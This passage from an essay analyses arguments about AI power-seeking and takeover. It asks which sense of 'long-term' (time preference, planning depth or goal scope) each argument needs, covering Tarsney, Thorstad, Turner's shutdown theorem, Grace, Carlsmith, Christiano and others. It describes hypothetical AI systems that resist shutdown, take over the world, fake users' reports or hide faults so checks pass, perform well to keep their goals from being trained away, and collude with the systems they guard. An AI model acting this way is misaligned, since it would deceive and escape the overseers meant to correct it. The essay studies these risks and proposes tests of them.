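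This problem matters less if an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney argues that most agents would find this tempting unless they already had good prospects without it (M close to 1 in the simple condition) or would have to accept serious downsides to get it, such as a high risk of failure (small p). In a world where many people, firms and AI systems keep one another in check, he thinks we may not be able to predict much about what an AI will do from the general usefulness of power.

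### From useful power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows AI would seek it to a catastrophic degree. He separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that even agents that pursue power might not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently.

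We can include such concerns in the simple condition by subtracting the harm the attempt would cause, as the agent itself values it:

p × M × D(T) − H > 1

If the flower-growing system counts the harm as ten times what it could achieve by planting now, the five-week route at 50 per cent a year needs an M of about 23 instead of 2.1. A system with a nearly complete garden could never justify that route, but one that wants unlimited flowers might, because a large enough M outweighs any fixed H. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and distinguishes it from an agent giving too little weight to human disempowerment.

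Impatience can make power-seeking more attractive here. In the condition, H is immediate harm. If the harm comes five years later, a system that discounts at 50 per cent a year counts a harm of 10 as only 1.3.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but is weaker evidence about what would motivate a system acting on its own. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better entries when the entries could fund outcomes the models had said they preferred.

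Tarsney also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. An agent that avoids shutdown so it can keep saving whales counts as seeking power in their sense. Gaining power also doesn't have to mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They would all give way to anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's.

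In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting method implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, the number of states is a poor guide to what they would do, including whether they would avoid shutdown.

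A defender of the theorem could reply that we should count only the differences an agent's goal refers to. For a system that wants flowers, all outcomes in Dreamland are equivalent, while outcomes in the outside world differ in how many flowers they contain. This reply seems right, but it removes much of the theorem's appeal. We need to know the scope of the agent's goal to decide which differences count, and we were supposed to learn something from the theorem without knowing that scope.

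Thorstad also objects to assuming that an agent could easily have had a rearranged version of its goals. He values helping an old woman across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. Swapping those values would make him favour robbing her, but that doesn't show he was lucky to end up with the values he has. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for a capable AI.

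Turner and colleagues accept that designers will try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney adds that the exact probability hardly matters for safety, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be serious. That is a good reason for caution, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the chance is that high, and he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have goals anything like random ones.

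Thorstad's simplified account of the theorem also gives the shutdown result for every discount factor below 1, although he notes in a footnote that the original argument uses no discounting. This difference helps his case, because Turner and colleagues' proof about shutdown wouldn't apply to an impatient AI system, whatever its goals. Such a system might still resist shutdown if resisting were quick and likely to work.

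### Power gained without long plans

All these arguments concern an agent that compares a route to power with an alternative. But Ngo's example of human expansion suggests that power can also build up through many small gains, without long plans.

The same thing can happen with a single agent that looks only a short way ahead. Suppose the flower-growing system can spend a month increasing its land by 5 per cent, with no risk of failure. At a discount rate of 50 per cent a year, a certain gain is worth a month's wait if it exceeds 3.4 per cent, so the system takes the land. It faces the same choice the next month and chooses the same way. After ten years it has about 350 times as much land, although it never considered more than the next month. It starts planting only when its land can no longer grow by more than 3.4 per cent a month.

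The human case is a looser comparison, because power accumulated across many people and generations, and no individual ended up with all of it. Many AI systems could similarly gain control over parts of an economy while each pursued a small advantage for itself. Ngo suggests that training AI systems to compete with one another might encourage this.

People may also pursue power partly because evolution gave them a direct desire for it. If training gave an AI system a similar desire, the simple condition wouldn't apply, because the system would value power as soon as it gained it. Even a very impatient system with no plans for using its power would then have a reason to get more.

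An AI system can also gain power without seeking it. A company might let a program manage a small investment fund, then a larger one after a good year, and eventually most of its money. The program could have a goal that covers only today's trades and no understanding of its growing influence, because the managers who kept giving it more money would be doing the planning.

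## Checking which of the three an AI-risk argument needs

A shipping company's AI plans routes three months ahead. Someone argues that such a "long-term" system would resist a shutdown next week, because most of its deliveries would then fail. That follows if the AI's goal is to get the cargo delivered. If its goal is only to produce a plan that the company accepts today, a shutdown next week would not interfere with that goal. The AI could produce the same three-month plan with either goal.

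A reader can find gaps like this in four steps:

1. Mark each use of "long-term", "horizon", "ambitious" and similar words.
2. Write down which property each one refers to: time preference, planning depth or goal scope. If it refers to something else, such as calendar reach or task time horizon, write that.
3. Work out which property the conclusion needs. It may need more than one.
4. Check whether the evidence concerns that property.

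If the evidence concerns a different property, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support.

### Grace on short-term goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would take control from humanity. One possible gap is that AI may not care enough about distant outcomes to have a reason to transform the world. For example, someone who mainly wants to win her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. AI systems might be similar. People "discount the future a lot", Grace writes. They have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so there may be little economic incentive to build AI with very long-term goals.

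The meaning of "long-term" changes during this argument. The opening claim is about time preference, the weight an agent gives to later outcomes. The chess example is about goal scope, because the player's goal ends with the game even if she is perfectly patient and looks nine plies ahead. The remark about people combines a claim about discounting with a claim about the dates their goals refer to.

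Neither of those claims implies the other. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent a year gives an outcome a century away less than 1 per cent of the weight it would have today. She would rarely have goals that distant, although 5 per cent is low compared with the 475 per cent estimated from questionnaires. Someone with no time preference might also lack such goals, because she cares only about people alive now or can't tell how her actions will turn out.

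Suppose a town's flood barrier will fail in a hundred years, and the residents have saved nothing to replace it. If they start saving when engineers announce the date, they hadn't foreseen the problem. If they knew the date but start saving only when they learn that the expected damage is far greater than they thought, discounting more likely explains the delay. If they start only when they learn that the flood would reach their own descendants' houses, their goal doesn't cover the rest of the town.

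The discounting claim is also too general. People discount small sums steeply in questionnaires but plan decades ahead, and house buyers pay substantial amounts for benefits a century away.

Grace's argument still holds for an AI that gives little weight to anything beyond the next few years, or whose goal ends within that time, because such an AI has little reason to begin a slow scheme for gaining power. Her point about economic incentives is also reasonable if it is about when people want things done. Few customers have goals for 2126, so few will pay for an AI that pursues such goals.

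But the incentive could favour goals that last for decades. Suppose a firm expects the same profit every year for ever and discounts at 7 per cent a year. About half its present value comes from profits more than ten years away, and about a thousandth from profits more than a century away. The firm therefore has a reason to buy an AI that protects its profits for decades, which is long enough for the AI to benefit from a five-year route to power.

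The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, expects strong incentives to train AI on goals such as maximising a company's profit over a year, but not on goals about distant galaxies trillions of years from now. He adds that people want AI to avoid harms much further in the future than a year. A developer wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, and nobody wants an AI to poison water that people will drink in a century.

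These wishes could give an AI goals about the distant future without giving it a reason to seek power. An AI can satisfy "don't poison the water" by doing nothing. "Make sure nobody ever poisons the water" is much more dangerous, because it covers what everyone else does and has no end date. A developer who wants the first goal has to avoid training the AI to pursue the second.

### How many years are enough

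*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies that people do have goals more than a hundred years ahead and would try to build AI that looks that far. This answers the claim about how far ahead people's goals lie, but the economic incentive to build such AI depends on how many people have these goals and what they would pay.

Their more important reply is that goals extending only a few years ahead are enough to be dangerous. If an AI could take over the world within a year, and they think it would need less time than that, a takeover could well be the most natural way to achieve goals due in the next few years.

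On this view, the AI's goal has to last longer than the takeover, but it doesn't have to be long-term in any absolute sense. How much longer it lasts makes a large difference. Suppose an AI wants to earn as much money as possible before a deadline and values later earnings as much as earlier ones. It could spend a year attempting a takeover, earning nothing during that year, with a 50% chance of success. If it failed, it would earn nothing afterward either.

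| Time until the deadline | Time left after the takeover | How many times faster it must then earn |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | None | No speed is enough |
| 13 months | 1 month | More than 26 |
| 3 years | 2 years | More than 3 |
| 10 years | 9 years | More than 2.2 |

The reply therefore depends on how quickly an AI could take over, and Jenner and Treutlein state their estimate without defending it there. It also applies only if the AI has a goal that controlling the world would help it achieve. It doesn't apply to the chess player, whose game will end long before she could gain such control. But it does weaken the broader claim that an AI needs very long-term goals to be dangerous.

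### From long plans to long-term goals

Some people argue that useful AI will need long-term goals because the work we want from it requires long plans. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen writes that competent research "requires at least some long-term goals". He says that someone who goes after ice cream whenever he sees it will be worse at other things and will try to correct the habit if he can, and that someone who ignores free money every Tuesday will be annoyed about it on Wednesday.

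These examples concern consistency over time. An exponential discounter is already consistent, however impatient it is, so it has nothing to correct. Correcting a hyperbolic discounter's inconsistency could make it more patient, because it would hold its later self to the patient choices it plans today.

Gillen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect capable agents to become more patient. It doesn't show that their goals will extend beyond their current work, because even a researcher who wants to finish one study by March, and wants nothing after that, has a reason to ignore the ice cream.

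Jenner and Treutlein base their argument on the difficulty of the task instead of its length. An AI that reliably does something all of humanity can't do, they argue, must find new ways of doing it, and most of these will involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to make tasks harder. For instance, winning an election becomes more difficult once the other side has an AI that is extremely good at placing advertisements.

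This argument needs an AI that can find plans involving manipulation, whether its goals are short-term or long-term. But somebody may be able to reject such a plan before the AI carries it out.

Carlsmith uses that possibility to criticise the step from "this task needs long-range planning" to "this task needs an AI with long-term goals". People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. Suppose a woman wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. She asks an AI for a plan, then for each next step as events unfold. The AI cares only about the reward she gives for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize the reward. If she can tell which suggestions are good, the AI earns the most reward by making suggestions that lead to the billion dollars.

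The AI in this example may need to work through many steps, and its plan reaches more than a year ahead, but its own goal ends when she judges the suggestion. The long-term goal is hers. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can talk her into approving bad plans, she gets plans that look good but fail, which is a different problem from plans for an AI takeover.

He accepts several reasons for remaining worried:

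- Some tasks may be too hard to check. He cites the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of building nanotechnology that people can steer.
- Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term.
- Someone might easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Systems trained directly on long-term results may simply work better.

The problems of checking and competition are relevant to whether long plans need long-term goals. The other two problems would matter even if no task needed a long-term goal. Carlsmith also thinks developers may well train AI on long-term goals even when they don't have to.

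He gives safety research as an area where they often wouldn't have to. An AI could write papers, run short experiments, look for faults in code and test security while people and other AI systems check its work fairly quickly. This conflicts with Gillen's claim about research, and an experiment could help decide between them by rewarding one AI only for the final result of a research project and another for an overseer's approval of each step, as in MONA. If the second did just as well, competent research wouldn't need an AI with long-term goals. If it fell further behind as the projects got longer, that would support Gillen's claim.

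The choice of judge matters too. In *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman considers an agent whose reward depends on the predicted long-term consequences of its actions. He thinks it might be a middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, but closer to long-term. He sees no reason why the agent wouldn't plan from the start to disempower people if an accurate prediction would show that doing so was useful.

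Both this agent and the woman's adviser receive their reward at once, so a short wait for reward doesn't guarantee a narrow goal. They differ in what earns the reward. The woman rejects illegal and unethical plans, while a reward based only on predicted profit would be high for any plan expected to make enough money.

### Barak and Edelman on short-term AI

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's main advantage over people will be in short-term, well-defined work. They accept that someone might build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they expect it to compete with people who have powerful short-term AI, and they doubt that it would have a decisive advantage. They compare a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers to one run entirely by AI.

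Part of their case is that better thinking helps less at longer range. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one for a few days, but eventually neither does better than the seasonal average. They also cite Swedish army test scores, which suggest that chief executives and politicians need less of the cognitive skill the tests measure than engineers, lawyers and doctors.

An AI trained with a reward only at the end of a run rarely learns anything from long runs if any step may lead to a dead end. If the chance of a dead end is 5 per cent at each step, the AI finishes 60 per cent of 10-step runs but 0.6 per cent of 100-step runs.

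Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning on a large scale of time, complexity and number of agents. They describe work as short-term if others can evaluate the product on its own merits. Designing a bridge is short-term work in this sense, even though the bridge may carry traffic for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. An AI that designs bridges could therefore plan deeply and care about the next hundred years of traffic, and still count as short-term.

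Their evidence about forecasting concerns the value of planning far ahead. It supports the claim that an AI chief executive wouldn't greatly outperform a human one, but it supports their conclusion about control only if gaining control requires accurate long-range forecasts. They expect AI to be good at hacking, which is a series of short tasks with quick results. They answer that defenders would have equally good tools.

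The argument about training is less convincing than it was in 2022, because AI systems' task time horizons have grown to around 12 hours. That is still far shorter than the years-long strategies Barak and Edelman had in mind.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to them. He agrees that AI will probably be best at short-term, well-defined decisions, and thinks deliberately focusing on such systems could significantly delay the most serious dangers. He puts almost no weight on the test scores, partly because executives also rely on long experience and firms don't always choose the most able candidates. He is also less confident than they are about defence. People might depend on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and if many systems had goals that people didn't intend, the defending systems might join the ones they were supposed to contain.

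His main objection is that AI could acquire long-term goals even if nobody needs it to plan far ahead. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software by running its code and watching what users say in the first hour. This rewards code that works, but also code that hides faults or fakes users' reports. Months later, the company discovers some of these tricks, labels them as bad and uses them in further training. The AI may learn not to cheat, or only to avoid cheating in ways that people will later detect. In the second case, it has acquired a goal about what people find out months from now, although the company wanted it only for short tasks.

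Christiano imagines that 5 per cent of AI systems have long-term goals and 95 per cent have short-term ones. If the short-term systems all cheat when they can and the long-term systems wait, late checks remove only short-term systems. If each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining short-term systems, the long-term systems' share rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. A system that had learned not to cheat would also survive the checks, so the result depends on how common such systems are.

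Edelman doubts that companies would let this happen. Some of the cheating would come to light and hurt the company itself, much as careless accounting does, and companies take costly steps to prevent that. Christiano replies that if there is no easy solution, competition will push companies to train away the problems they can see.

Christiano also suggests that an AI might happen to form a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to perform well, because otherwise further training might change the goal. Many long-term goals would lead to good performance in this way, but very few short-term goals would. He put the chance at perhaps 25 per cent that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes. Edelman answers that it would have to happen almost every time to defeat his and Barak's argument, since people could otherwise use the powerful systems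 that had kept short-term goals. Christiano thinks it would help if only some systems formed long-term goals, but people might still struggle to tell which ones had.

Christiano's arguments concern goal scope and don't depend on an AI being exceptionally good at long-range planning, so Barak and Edelman's evidence about forecasting doesn't rebut them. But he supports them only by reasoning about what training might favour and roughly guessing the probabilities. Researchers could test the first argument by training AI systems with checks made a week after the work, then giving them a chance to cheat in a way that nobody could discover for a month. A system that had learned not to cheat would still refrain, while one that had learned only to avoid being caught after a week might cheat.

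### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo explicitly separates some of these properties. He describes a goal-directed system using six traits, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Trait | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes |
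| Scale | Takes account of effects over large distances and long periods |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change |

Because planning and scale are different traits, Ngo's list can describe the site manager, who plans deeply for a hospital but cares mainly about her garden. It can also describe an AI that understands the distant future but has learned to consider only certain kinds of plan.

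Scale, however, covers both space and time. A conservator who cares about one cathedral for a century has a goal that is small in space but long in time, while the reverse is true of a controller that balances a continent's electricity for the next few minutes. They would have different reasons to seek power. The conservator could benefit from ten years of fundraising. The controller would have no use for money that arrived in ten years, but it might benefit from controlling every power station on the continent at once.

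Ngo's example of an AI that runs a company also combines distance and duration, since the AI would consider worldwide consequences over years or decades. That goal covers a very large area but a fairly short period, so evidence that an AI cares about the whole world wouldn't show that it cares about the next century. Scale also doesn't explain why an agent ignores later effects, which may be because it discounts them or because its goal has ended by then. We would need to assess distance, duration and discounting separately to judge whether the agent would start a slow scheme or only a fast one.

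### From longer tasks to longer-term goals

METR's task time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not on what an AI's goal refers to or how it values later outcomes. Growth in these horizons therefore doesn't show that AI systems are developing longer-term goals, though it can seem to, partly because people use "horizon" for both.

The length of the tasks an AI completes doesn't show how far ahead its goals reach. An AI could translate a 600-page novel, which would take a human translator months, with no goal beyond the current paragraph. Another AI could spend two minutes setting up a yearly payment to a seed bank because it wants the seeds to survive until 2200.

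Longer tasks might still make longer-term goals more likely. Developers may train systems on longer runs with a reward for the final result, and Carlsmith expects training on long-term goals to make systems more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training run. If a system works for 12 hours without losing track of its task, something is also keeping it directed at the result, but that could be a program that reminds it of its instructions after every step. Any goal the system does have may end when the task does.

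Researchers could test for a longer-term goal by giving an agent two unrelated tasks on consecutive days. On the first day, the agent could spend an hour building a tool that would help only with the second task, which would lower its score on the first. The researchers would tell it about the benefit, so that it couldn't skip the tool merely because it failed to foresee its use, but they wouldn't instruct it to care about the second task. An agent that wanted only to complete the current task would never build the tool. If agents with longer task time horizons built it more often, that would be some evidence that longer-term goals are developing alongside longer task time horizons.

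The table sets out what each argument still needs.

| Argument | Property needed | Property evidenced | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace: AI with short-term goals would have no reason to take over | Steep discounting, or a goal that ends before power could help | People's discounting and the dates of their goals | Tests of AI systems' own goals, and evidence on how long a takeover would take |
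| Jenner and Treutlein: goals of a few years are dangerous enough | A goal that outlasts a takeover and benefits from it | None directly; they estimate the speed of a takeover | Evidence for that speed, and for what the AI would gain |
| Gillen: competent research needs long-term goals | Goal scope that extends far into the future | Consistency from one day to the next | A comparison of rewards for each step with rewards for the final result |
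| Carlsmith: long plans don't always need an AI with long-term goals | Deep planning together with a narrow goal | Both, but only in a thought experiment | Trials of whether people can check plans they couldn't have made |
| Barak and Edelman: AI would lack a decisive long-term advantage | Long-range planning, if control depends on it | The limited value of planning far ahead | Evidence on whether a series of short tasks could gain control |
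| Christiano: training for short tasks can produce long-term goals | Goal scope that extends beyond training | None directly; he reasons about what training favours | Chances to cheat that nobody could discover until after the usual checks |
| Longer task time horizons show longer-term goals | Goal scope or time preference | Success on tasks that take people longer | A choice between today's task and an unrelated one tomorrow |
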